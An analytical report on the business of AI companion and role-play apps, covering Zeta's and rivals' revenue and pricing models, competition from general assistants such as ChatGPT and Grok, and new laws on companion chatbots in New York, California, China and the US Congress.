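The companion apps that earn well sell extras on top of a subscription or free access, so the people who use them most also tend to pay most. The best evidence comes from Zeta, a Korean role-play app whose maker, Scatter Lab, reported revenue of 70.9 billion won (about $48 million) and an operating profit of 5.2 billion won for the first half of 2026. Scatter Lab is unusual in publishing a profit. Several rivals report high revenue, but that doesn't show whether they are profitable.

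### Zeta's results

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | about 5.2 billion won | 0.9 billion won (derived) | 17% |
| January–November 2025 | 22.9 billion won | 2.6 billion won | 11% |
| All of 2025 | 26.7 billion won | – | – |
| First half of 2026 | 70.9 billion won | 5.2 billion won | 7% |

All these figures come from the company. The first row is from Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025), and the second is from Moon's article in The Investor, a Korean business site.

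Scatter Lab's profit is growing but its margin is shrinking. In the first half of 2026 it earned about three times as much profit per quarter as a year earlier, on almost seven times the revenue. Its costs came to 65.7 billion won, and an 8 percent rise would have eliminated the profit. Heavy advertising in Japan and the United States may explain much of the lower margin, but the half-year figures don't show how much the company spent on it.

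Revenue rose suddenly, from an average of 2.1 billion won a month between January and November 2025 to about 3.8 billion in December and an average of 11.8 billion a month in the first half of 2026. The number of users in South Korea grew far less, from about 1.1 million a month around the end of 2025 to an average of 1.29 million.

Japan accounts for only part of the increase. DigitalToday (2026) reports that Zeta was earning about 75 million won a day there in early 2026. At that rate, Japan would have brought in 13.6 billion won over six months, about a fifth of the total. Unless Japanese revenue rose well above that rate, most of the increase came from higher spending per user in Korea or from newer markets such as the United States.

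### Why Appfigures counted only $33 million

Appfigures estimated that consumers spent $33 million on Zeta in the same six months, about two-thirds of the revenue Scatter Lab reported. The gap is $15 million at the exchange rate Moon uses, about 1,470 won to the dollar.

Most of the gap probably comes from web payments and advertising, which Appfigures doesn't cover. Zeta shows adverts, and its website had passed a million monthly visitors by the end of 2025, according to DigitalToday. Scatter Lab may also earn a little from other products.

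Appfigures' store estimate for Zeta is probably gross (before store fees), like its total for the category, which means about a third of Scatter Lab's revenue came from outside the stores. The gap would also almost disappear if the estimate were what Scatter Lab keeps after a 30 percent store fee, because consumers would then have paid $47 million through the stores. But that would leave only about $1 million for web payments and advertising together, which seems too little for an app with that much web traffic.

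A payment on the web is also worth more to the company, because it doesn't have to pay the store's fee.

### How Zeta can afford heavy users

Zeta's users chat even more than Character.AI's did. They averaged 2 hours and 46 minutes a day in June 2025, according to Daum's *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, which cites the Korean data service Mobile Index. That was more time than people spent on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram.

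Scatter Lab can afford this partly because its replies are cheap to produce. It runs Zeta on its own language model, Spotwrite-1, so it doesn't pay another company for each reply. It also rents graphics processors and can adjust the number to demand. The Asia Business Daily's *ScatterLab Zeta switches to AI-specialized 'KakaoCloud'* reports that this arrangement, which began in 2024, cut the cost of a chat session by a third. The figure comes from an announcement by the cloud provider, which has an interest in making the saving look large.

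Computing a reply cost Scatter Lab less than about 0.6 won (0.04 cents) in 2025, based on the company's own numbers. Its total costs, including salaries and advertising, were about 1.4 billion won a month, spread over more than 2.3 billion messages. Financial News calls these "conversations", but they must be messages, since the average monthly user would otherwise have held about 70 conversations a day.

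Profits depend on revenue per user as well as low costs. In the second quarter of 2025, Zeta earned about $1.07 a month per monthly user and spent about 89 cents on everything from computing to pay. Character.AI earned 44 cents per user in its best month. If Zeta had earned as little, it would have lost money too, despite its cheaper replies.

### From open chat to stories

In an open-ended chat, the user has to keep thinking of something to write. This suits people who enjoy writing, but others run out of ideas or get tired. Many newer products therefore put several characters in a story and let the user continue by tapping a ready-made choice, such as following a stranger or going home. The characters can also move the plot along when the user has nothing to add.

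Zeta added a "visual novel mode" in September 2026. A visual novel tells its story through text over pictures of the characters. *스캐터랩 '제타', AI 캐릭터 대화 따라 표정·배경 바뀐다* (이, 2026) reports that the characters' expressions and the background change with the conversation, and that the AI can introduce new characters and make outfits. Zeta already had a button that draws the current scene and a feature that reads a character's lines aloud.

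A story gives a company more to sell than a chat does. The company can charge for the next chapter, a picture of a scene or a new outfit, and a cliffhanger is a natural place to ask for payment. In a chat, it can mainly sell more messages, better memory and fewer restrictions. Stories can cost more to produce, though, because the AI has to write for several characters and may have to draw them.

Bside's players returned at higher rates after an adventure than after a chat, which is some evidence that the change helps. The visual novel mode came out after the first half of 2026, so it can't explain Zeta's results for that period. Zeta was already a story app, so its profits are better evidence for role play in general than for pictures and ready-made choices.

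### Enjoy's two currencies

Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026) describes Enjoy-AI Town as an AI version of The Sims, a game about running characters' everyday lives. Users start by creating a version of themselves rather than a companion. Someone who wants to become a billionaire begins as a tramp and works up through street trading and business, buying property and keeping pets along the way.

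The app has two currencies:

- Coins buy food, gifts and items made by other users. Feeding a character and giving it presents raises its level of intimacy, which gradually unlocks hugging, kissing and raising a child together. Users can earn Coins through tasks, invitations to friends and a puzzle game, or buy them.
- Hearts pay for new story chapters and some of the main interactions. Users get a few when their account reaches a new level but have to buy most of them.

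Enjoy also sells three subscriptions that speed up relationships. The dearer ones include more Hearts, a better language model and more voice messages.

Users spend hearts on things that use computing, since the AI has to write each new chapter. The other currency buys items such as a hat or a plate of pasta, which cost almost nothing to supply once someone has made them, so the company and the creator keep most of what users pay. Enjoy pays creators a commission when other users buy their work, which gives them a reason to keep adding items.

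Users object when free currency becomes scarce. Some earned 500 to 800 Coins a day from the puzzle game until Enjoy changed its rewards in August 2026. They then complained on Reddit that they could hardly collect enough. Others complain that characters forget shared events, or invent events and insist they happened. Revenue still rose from $533,000 in August to $725,000 in October, according to estimates from the tracker Diandian Data.

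Enjoy's revenue then jumped to $3.0 million in the 30 days to 28 November, almost five times the total for the previous 30 days, while downloads rose by only 74 percent. Huxiu credits the app's design, but most of that design was in place before the jump. Enjoy may have benefited because rival apps had just disappeared from Apple's store. 이 (2026) reports in *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* that PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai went missing there between 15 and 22 October, in countries including the United States, where Enjoy earned 86 percent of its November revenue. Enjoy may also have started a large advertising campaign. A single month of revenue can't show whether the new customers will keep paying.

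### Flat fees and heavy users

Many companion apps charge a flat monthly fee, which is simple and lets users chat without tracking their usage. But heavy users cost the company more without paying more.

Suppose an app sells a $10 subscription, of which it keeps $7, and each reply costs it 0.1 cents. It could instead sell replies in packs of 1,000 for $2, of which it keeps $1.40. Or it could include 5,000 replies in the $10 subscription and sell packs to anyone who wants more.

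| User | Replies a month | Computing cost | Profit, flat fee | Profit, packs only | Profit, subscription plus packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1,000 | $1 | $6.00 | $0.40 | $6.00 |
| Regular | 5,000 | $5 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Heavy | 20,000 | $20 | −$13.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| All three | 26,000 | $26 | −$5.00 | $10.40 | $16.00 |

With the flat fee, the app loses money on anyone who uses more than 7,000 replies, and it needs the profit from more than two light users to cover the loss on one heavy user. The share of heavy users is also likely to grow, because light users have the least reason to renew. With packs, heavy users become the most profitable customers.

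The combination earns the most in this example because light users pay for replies they never use and heavy users pay for every reply they get. Tipsy Chat, a role-play app with three subscription levels and virtual gems, has the features needed for it, as does Enjoy. The example assumes that people chat just as much when they pay per message. In practice, some heavy users would cut back or move to a cheaper app, since their bill would rise from $10 to $40.

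Charging by use also protects an app from losses when improving its product raises its costs. If a longer memory doubled the cost of a reply, the flat-fee app would lose $3 a month on the regular user and $33 on the heavy one. Storychat avoids this by charging more per message when users choose a larger memory.

Lifetime subscriptions are the riskiest kind of flat fee, because the customers who love the product most would cost the company the most. Replika has sold them for about $300, which would leave $210 after a 30 percent store fee. At the costs in the table, that pays for three and a half years of regular use but less than 11 months of heavy use. Luka could still make a profit, because many buyers stop using an app long before that money runs out and replies keep getting cheaper.

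### Adverts for people who never pay

Most users of a free app never buy anything, so an app has to limit their use or show them adverts. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, told Moon that because every interaction has a computing cost, "an ad-supported model only works if users stay highly engaged".

Profit from adverts depends on how many replies each advert pays for. Engagement alone isn't enough, because a user who chats twice as long sees more adverts but also costs twice as much. If an advertiser pays $5 per thousand views, each view earns half a cent, which covers ten replies at 0.05 cents each. At $1 per thousand views, it covers only two, and few people would put up with an advert after every second reply. Longer use also gives the company more time to recover what it spent on attracting the user.

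Advertising rates differ widely between countries, which is one reason Scatter Lab wants to grow in North America. Moon reports that the company expects adverts there to bring in more relative to their cost. But it would also have to pay more to attract each user, so higher rates would not necessarily mean higher profits.

### What a download is worth

In the first half of 2026, consumers spent about $11 per download on Zeta and about $0.95 per download on Emochi, another character-chat app. Both figures are app-store spending divided by downloads in those six months. Emochi's figure is close to the norm, since companion apps had taken in about a dollar per download over their lifetimes by mid-2025.

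The $11 overstates what a typical new user pays, because it includes spending in 2026 by people who downloaded Zeta in 2024 or 2025. Zeta had about 3 million users by June 2025, and if they and other early users accounted for half of the spending, new downloads brought in only $5.50 each. For an app that is gaining users quickly, the figure looks too low because many of its newest users haven't had time to pay.

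Timing alone can't explain the difference between the two apps. Even if half of the spending on Zeta came from earlier users and none of the spending on Emochi did, Zeta would still earn almost six times as much per new download. Part of the remaining difference could come from where the users live. Zeta's largest markets are Japan, the United States and South Korea, where people can afford to pay more than in many of the countries where companion apps are popular.

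A better comparison would take everyone who downloaded each app in a given month and average their spending over the next year. An app could spend up to that average, minus fees and computing costs, on attracting each user. Zeta can probably outbid most rivals for users if its new users bring in nearly as much money as its old ones.

### High revenue without a published profit

| Company or app | Published figure | Period | Kind of evidence |
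|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter Lab (Zeta) | 70.9 billion won revenue, 5.2 billion won operating profit | First half of 2026 | Stated by the company |
| Zeta | $33 million in app-store spending | First half of 2026 | Estimated by Appfigures |
| Chai | $120 million yearly revenue rate | 2026 | Reported, unaudited |
| Wrtn (Crack and other services) | 47.1 billion won revenue, 105.9 billion won operating expenses | 2025 | Audited |
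| MiniMax (Talkie, Xingye and other products) | $79 million revenue | 2025 | Accounts of a listed company |
| Enjoy-AI Town | $3.0 million revenue | 30 days to 28 November 2026 | Estimated by Diandian Data |

A yearly revenue rate like Chai's is normally a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $120 million means about $10 million a month. That is plausible for one of the two highest earners in the category. But the $120 million isn't a year's actual revenue, and it doesn't account for what Chai spends. The rate may also have fallen since Chai disappeared from Apple's store in October.

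Wrtn, another Korean company, shows that revenue and profit can be very different. It launched in 2021 as a service offering access to several chatbots and now runs Crack, a story app that is Zeta's main rival in Korea. In March 2026, Wrtn was on track to pass $100 million in annual recurring revenue (Gordon, 2026, *Korean startup Wrtn is on track to pass $100M*). Zeta's revenue in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about $97 million a year, so the two companies have similar revenue.

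Wrtn's first audited accounts show a large loss in 2025, even though its revenue grew 15-fold. The Asia Business Daily's *RYUTEN Achieves 15-Fold Sales Growth Last Year*, which spells the company's name differently, reports that operating expenses were more than twice revenue. Wrtn spent about 29.4 billion won on advertising and promotion, and would still have lost about the same amount without that spending. The accounts include its services for businesses, so they don't show whether Crack makes money on its own.

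MiniMax's accounts also mix its companion apps with other products, but they suggest that a larger share of users are paying. About 3.4 percent of its monthly users paid in 2024 and 6.4 percent in the first nine months of 2025. Dividing all of its 2025 revenue by the number of paying users gives only $44 each for the year, and the true average must be lower because some of the revenue came from business customers. MiniMax therefore seems to rely on many small payments.

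Replika has no comparable financial accounts. It has 42 million registered users, but we can't calculate its revenue from that number and its subscription prices without knowing how many people subscribe.

### Could Zeta's profits disappear?

Zeta may depend on a small number of big spenders. Consumers spent about $5.5 million a month on it through the app stores in the first half of 2026. If it had about 2 million monthly users worldwide and one in ten paid, the average payer spent about $28 a month. If only one in twenty paid, the average was $55. The average would be as low as $11 only if a quarter of users paid, which would be remarkable for a free app. Mobile games earn money in much the same way, so this isn't necessarily a weakness, but losing a few thousand big spenders could reduce Zeta's revenue by a larger percentage than its user count.

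Young people are a particular concern because more than 90 percent of Zeta's users are in their teens or twenties. After criticism in South Korea's parliament, Scatter Lab announced that by the end of 2026 it would limit teenagers by default to three hours of use a day and 100,000 won (about $68) in spending a month. 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다*, reports that Crack will adopt the same limits in early 2027 but let teenagers exceed them with a guardian's consent.

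The spending limit would reduce revenue only if many teenagers spend more than $68 a month. The time limit could save money. A teenager who chats for five hours a day without paying costs the company more in computing than one who stops after three, and the company loses only the advertising revenue from the last two hours. The limits are therefore a smaller threat to profit than they might seem, unless most big spenders are under age.

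Competition is a more serious threat. Rivals can copy a pricing plan or a story format within months, and DigitalToday reports that three of the ten fastest-growing companion apps in early 2026 were Korean. Scatter Lab's margin fell from 17 to 7 percent as the field became more crowded. The company may have had to spend more to win each user, but it could also have chosen to invest in new countries while it could afford to. The forecast depends on which explanation is right, because Scatter Lab can decide to stop expanding but has no control over its rivals' advertising.

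A rival could copy Zeta's prices more easily than its library of user-made characters or its language model, which already handles billions of messages a month at low cost. But users can rebuild a favourite character elsewhere from a few pages of text, and as model prices fall, having its own cheap model gives Zeta less of an advantage.

Scatter Lab says it first made a profit in the fourth quarter of 2024, seven months after Zeta's launch, and was still profitable in mid-2026. But it earned most of its revenue to date in the first half of 2026, so it has operated at its present size for only a few months. It is too early to tell whether many of the customers behind that increase will stay for a year.

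Since early November, new iPhone users have also been unable to download Zeta from Apple's store. Existing users can still use the app, renew subscriptions and buy extras, and newcomers can use the website. Profit could rise at first if Scatter Lab cuts ads that send people to Apple's store for the app. But if subscribers cancel at the 20 percent a month assumed for the invented app in the opening section, about half of those who pay through Apple would leave within three months, and few new ones would replace them.

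## Will general assistants take the users?

General assistants already reach most of the people who talk to an AI about personal matters, but they don't appear to have taken much money from companion apps. Spending on the apps kept rising after xAI added romantic characters to Grok. Apps that offer friendly conversation and support are the most exposed to competition from assistants, and story apps are the least exposed. The main protection for romantic and sexual apps is the largest companies' reluctance to offer sexual content, which could change.

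### Why assistants could win

Assistants start with far more users than companion apps. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44 percent of US adults ever use ChatGPT, 24 percent use Gemini and 8 percent use Grok, compared with 3 percent for Character.AI. Someone who wants to talk may well already have an assistant on their phone, so they wouldn't have to find another app or create a character.

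A companion subscription is also an extra expense for people who can talk to an assistant about a bad day at no added cost. Moore reports that only 4.5 percent of US consumers were paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. For most people, then, the alternative to a companion app is free, and it often runs on a newer model than a small developer can afford.

Some people also become attached to an assistant without looking for company. The Reddit study *My Boyfriend is AI* found that relationships tended to grow out of practical use rather than a search for a partner. This gives assistants an advantage with future users, but it also means some people who now have an AI partner in ChatGPT would never have downloaded Replika. They add to the demand for AI companionship without reducing companion apps' revenue.

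Better memory and voice may matter less. In the month-long British trial described earlier, access to past conversations didn't make the AI more engaging. Enock and Margetts (2026) found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that only 1 percent of people who use language models at least weekly rely mainly on voice replies, and another 12 percent use voice and text about equally.

### Why large companies hold back

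The largest companies have little to gain from taking over this market. ChatGPT earns about 60 percent of all generative AI app revenue, a share that would have been worth about $1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Romantic companion apps averaged about $81 million in revenue a quarter in the first half of the year. Even if ChatGPT had taken all of it, its app revenue would have risen by only about 7 percent. The possible gain is larger if offering romance would also attract people who have never paid for a companion app, but so is the risk to the company's reputation.

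Companion users are also expensive to serve on a free plan or a flat subscription, because they chat for so long. Zeta's users averaged nearly three hours a day in mid-2025, compared with about seven minutes for ChatGPT's users. Meanwhile, Moore finds that the biggest spenders on consumer AI mostly buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work.

OpenAI nevertheless came close to entering the romantic market. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, and he defended the plan when critics objected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 2025). The company delayed this "adult mode" twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026).

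OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Business priorities probably mattered too. CSET's *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) summarises an Axios article that places the retreat within a wider move from experimental consumer features to business tools. In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

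OpenAI has also tried to limit teenagers' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teen version, launched in August 2026, is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user.

OpenAI's retreat removed the biggest immediate threat to romantic apps. But the obstacles were not mainly technical, and the company could revive the plan if it faced new competitive pressure or saw research it found reassuring.

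### Grok's companions

xAI made the opposite choice. It has offered Ani and other animated companions to Grok's paying subscribers since July 2025. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* describes the companions as part of a push to increase the time people spend in Grok. Musk championed a new measure for this, "user active seconds".

Grok's audience has grown since the launch, but it isn't clear how many people use the companions. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports that monthly users rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million three months later. That total covers all of Grok's AI features, so it includes people who have never spoken to Ani.

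Two recent xAI employees told the technology publication The Information that they estimated well over half of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role play and similar uses, according to a passage quoted by Gruber (2026). The estimate doesn't separate conversation from pictures. Herald Business reports that even Grok's coding model received many requests for pornographic material, apparently because it was cheaper to use. People who choose a coding model to save money probably want explicit material more than a relationship with a particular character.

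Some of Grok's customers object to restrictions. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, published complaints about Grok that he had obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission. One customer wrote that a bank had refunded a payment because of "a mass cancellation". One complaint doesn't show that many people cancelled, but the demand for uncensored content resembles the anger at Replika when it removed erotic role play.

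Grok has done no obvious damage to companion apps' revenue, which kept rising after Grok introduced its companion Ani and doubled between January and August 2026. Revenue might have grown even faster without Grok. But Grok is a fairly weak test of competition from general assistants, because far fewer people use it than ChatGPT and only subscribers could use its companions.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

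Users' reaction to losing GPT-4o showed that an assistant can inspire the kind of attachment that companion apps try to create. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After users protested, OpenAI restored it within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

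*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, such as by calling it a friend or companion. Thirteen percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, almost four each on average, so they show how strongly some people felt but not how many felt that way. Wu later collected almost 62,000 original posts covering both the first and final withdrawals, which suggests the protest was more than a brief reaction to a new product.

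OpenAI treated some of this attachment as a problem to correct, and listed a reduction in unhealthy "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen a specific one. That may be a sensible safety measure for an assistant, but a companion app would be hard to sell if its character changed whenever the user became upset.

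Companion apps can compete with general assistants by keeping their models unchanged. A small developer that runs an open-weight model can keep the same version for as long as it can pay for the computing, while an assistant company has good reasons to replace old models. But users have no guarantee that a companion app will stay the same. Replika changed its characters without warning in 2023, and Soulmate shut down.

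It isn't clear where GPT-4o's most attached users went. Lai quotes one post, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini," which would mean moving to another assistant. Companion app revenue grew by about 30 percent in the quarter when OpenAI retired the model, compared with an average of 23 percent a quarter since early 2023, a difference worth about $8 million. Some of that could have come from former GPT-4o users, but consumers were spending about $5.5 million a month on Zeta alone, so Zeta's growth could easily account for all of it.

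### Meta's characters

Meta can offer AI characters to a larger audience than any companion app could reach. In September 2023 it introduced characters in its messaging apps, some with celebrities' faces, and withdrew the celebrity versions less than a year later. In July 2024 it opened AI Studio, where people in the United States could create and share characters.

The early failure suggests that famous faces and a huge audience aren't enough, although the models of 2023 were also weaker. Pew found that 14 percent of US adults ever use Meta AI, but this is a poor guide to demand for Meta's characters, because many of those adults may only use the assistant to look something up.

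Meta is still the large company best placed to compete with apps such as Character.AI. People can share characters on its social networks, and its advertising income can pay for free conversations. It could therefore match the size of those apps' character libraries more easily than a company that sells a single assistant.

### Do people switch, or use both?

The Elon University survey is the best evidence of which products people with personal uses for AI have tried. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that in the six months before the survey, 83 percent had used ChatGPT, 64 percent Gemini, 33 percent Meta AI, 19 percent Grok and 8 percent Character.AI. These figures favour assistants because the pollster recruited people who used models such as ChatGPT, and because respondents could have used each product for any purpose. Only 9 percent of respondents had used AI for romantic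 chat.

In the same survey, 47 percent regularly used two or more chatbots. About 80 of the 1,000 respondents had used Character.AI, and most of them had probably used an assistant too. We would expect this overlap if the products met different needs, but a one-time survey can't show whether people were gradually moving from one to the other.

Companion platforms also have a regular audience in Britain. Enock and Margetts found that 20.2 percent of their sample had used one. Of these users, 31 percent had done so only once or twice, but 44 percent, or about 9 percent of the whole sample, did so at least weekly. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that a quarter of regular language model users sought meaningful conversation from the models. Both kinds of product evidently attract people who want to talk, but these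 figures don't show how many use both.

Direct reports of switching are rare. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 2.9 percent of posts mentioned moving between platforms and 3.5 percent mentioned having several companions at once. The study covers popular posts, and people who switch may not mention it, so the true rate could be much higher. But the posts give no sign of a mass move from companion apps to ChatGPT.

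*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared survey responses from 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Participants ranked 16 roles the chatbot might play for them, with 16 as the highest rank.

| Role | Average rank, ChatGPT | Average rank, Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
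| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Romantic or other partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

ChatGPT and Replika overlap most in giving advice and support, and least in acting as a partner. Replika users also reported much more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did. Some of the gap may come from the sample, since some participants were recruited through online groups for fans of each product. People who already wanted a friend or partner were also more likely to choose Replika. Still, heavy use alone doesn't seem to lead most people to treat ChatGPT as a companion.

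### If assistants added romantic role play

An assistant is a substitute for a companion app if people use it instead of the app. It is a complement if using it makes them more likely to use the app too, just as seeing a film can lead people to buy the book.

Suppose companion apps have 4 million subscribers who each pay $10 a month, half of them for romance and half for stories. Assistants then add romantic role play at no extra charge, and 10 million people try it.

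In the substitute case, 40 percent of the romance subscribers and 5 percent of the story subscribers cancel. In the complement case, nobody cancels, and 2 percent of the people who try romance in an assistant subscribe to a companion app because they want a more explicit or more lasting character.

| Case | Romance, monthly revenue | Stories, monthly revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
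| Substitute | $12 million | $19 million | $31 million |
| Complement | $22 million | $20 million | $42 million |
| Both effects together | $14 million | $19 million | $33 million |

Both effects can occur together, as some people leave the apps and others discover them. To replace the 900,000 lost subscribers, 9 percent of the people who tried the new feature would have to subscribe to a companion app. That would be a high rate, given that perhaps one in 43 of Character.AI's users paid. At 2 percent, the apps would replace those subscribers only if 45 million people tried the feature. ChatGPT's audience is large enough for that to be possible, but the audience for Grok's companions, which are limited to subscribers, probably isn't.

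A free alternative could also reduce revenue without anyone switching, so the loss would not show up in user numbers. If companion apps had to cut their price from $10 to $7.50 to keep all 4 million subscribers, revenue would fall to $30 million, slightly less than in the substitute case.

If ChatGPT offered romance for free, it would probably take more users from companion apps than it sent to them, because many customers of romantic apps could get something similar from a product they already use. The loss would be smaller if OpenAI allowed only mild content or frequently interrupted emotional conversations, since dissatisfied users might then move to apps with fewer limits. The best test would be to track the same people's spending before and after such a launch.

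### Which apps are most exposed

Apps that sell friendly conversation and emotional support are the most exposed to competition from general assistants, which already offer both for free. A page of instructions can also make a general model much more comforting. People who love their Replika may stay for years, but someone who feels lonely for the first time is likely to try ChatGPT before downloading a companion app. These apps would therefore lose new users first and existing subscribers later.

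If general assistants took most of the demand for friendly conversation, companion apps could lose many users but little revenue. The category's highest earners, such as PolyBuzz and Zeta, offer many characters rather than one lasting friend.

Romantic apps have more to lose, because they earn about half of the category's app-store revenue. Apps that sell simple flirting would be in the most danger if ChatGPT allowed it. Very explicit services would be safer, because even an adult mode would probably have limits. Apps whose users are attached to a particular character would also be safer.

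Story apps are the least exposed to competition from general assistants. ChatGPT can act out a story, but games and role play account for only about 10 million of its messages a day. Zeta, with a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, handled about 77 million messages a day in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the ChatGPT study may have classed some interactive fiction as writing, and Zeta may count the AI's replies as well as users' messages. But even half of Zeta's total would be almost four times ChatGPT's figure for games and role play.

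General assistants lack a choice of characters that other people have made and tested, with pictures and a scene ready to begin. An assistant company could build such a library, but it would have to attract writers as well as readers. Companies that own famous characters may be a bigger threat to story apps than general assistants are. One such company, Disney, now has most of Character.AI's former staff.

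## Can laws, lawsuits and app stores shrink the market?

Laws and lawsuits can ruin individual companies, but they have not visibly reduced spending on companion apps. Current rules in New York and California mainly require warnings and crisis referrals, which cost a large app little. A ban on minors would probably reduce companion apps' total revenue by less than a fifth, although no company has published what its under-age customers spend. Apple can do more damage faster, because removing an app from its store cuts off new customers of every age.

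Outside pressure can reach revenue in four ways:

- Bans and age checks remove under-age users and may put off adults too.
- Compliance costs money even if nobody stops using the app.
- Courts and regulators can make a company pay for harm.
- App stores and card networks can cut off new customers or their payments.

### Rules in force and bills in Congress

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). California's followed on 1 January 2026 and China's on 15 July. Neither federal bill in the table had become law by early December 2026.

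| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Systems that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue | A protocol for suicidal users; a notice that the AI isn't human, daily and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs | A published suicide protocol; for known minors, break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
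| China, interim measures | Public services in China that offer human-like emotional interaction | Detection of distress, crisis intervention, curbs on addictive use | The Cyberspace Administration enforces the rules |
| GUARD Act (Senate bill) | AI companions, including fictional characters | Age verification for every user and a ban on minors | Up to $250,000 per violation |
| KIDS Act (passed by the House) | Chatbots, social media, games and other services | Safeguards for minors | Civil penalties through the Federal Trade Commission; state lawsuits |

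New York's law gives enforcement to the state's attorney general and sends the fines to a suicide prevention fund (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025). California lets injured users sue, and Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) advised operators to comply promptly because of possible damages claims. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. That would give outsiders a rough measure of how many users of each app are in crisis.

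The notices probably won't reduce use much. Even on OpenCharacter, where the top 1 percent of users spend three to four hours a day, few people are likely to chat for three hours without a break.

California's extra duties towards children apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks about age has fewer duties than one that does. The KIDS Act would remove that advantage because its chatbot provisions would also apply when a company "should have known" a user's age (Congressional Research Service, *The House Passes the KIDS Act*, 2026).

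Five government bodies issued China's rules, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the rules exempt work assistants and some educational and scientific services. The rules also bar companies from training AI on sensitive personal data from companion chats, which could make the apps harder to improve. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* lists a user identification requirement under Article 12.

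The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public in China (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The December 2025 draft explicitly excluded products aimed at users abroad (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*). A Chinese developer that finds the rules expensive therefore has a reason to seek growth overseas.

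### How far could US law go?

The GUARD Act is the strictest of the federal bills. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would make companies freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. The bill would also allow fines of up to $250,000 per offence for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or induces them to harm themselves.

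Its definition of a companion covers persistent fictional characters that simulate a relationship or emotional interaction, so role-play apps would struggle to argue that they only sell stories. It could also cover a general assistant that responds as a friend would when a user shares their feelings.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026). The House passed the milder KIDS Act by 267 to 117 on 29 June, but *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House had removed a legal duty of care that senators consider essential. *Kids’ safety package wins House approval*, an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), called the package's chances of passing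 both chambers dim. In August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced its own proposals, including a CHATBOT Act, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

States have moved faster. New York's legislature passed a second bill in June 2026, which still needed the governor's signature. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes it as a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The State Senate's text is titled a prohibition on "unsafe AI companion features for minors", which suggests that an app could keep teenage users if it removed those features. Pennsylvania's House passed a chatbot bill in September over a leading Republican's objection that it was invasive, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*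 (2026).

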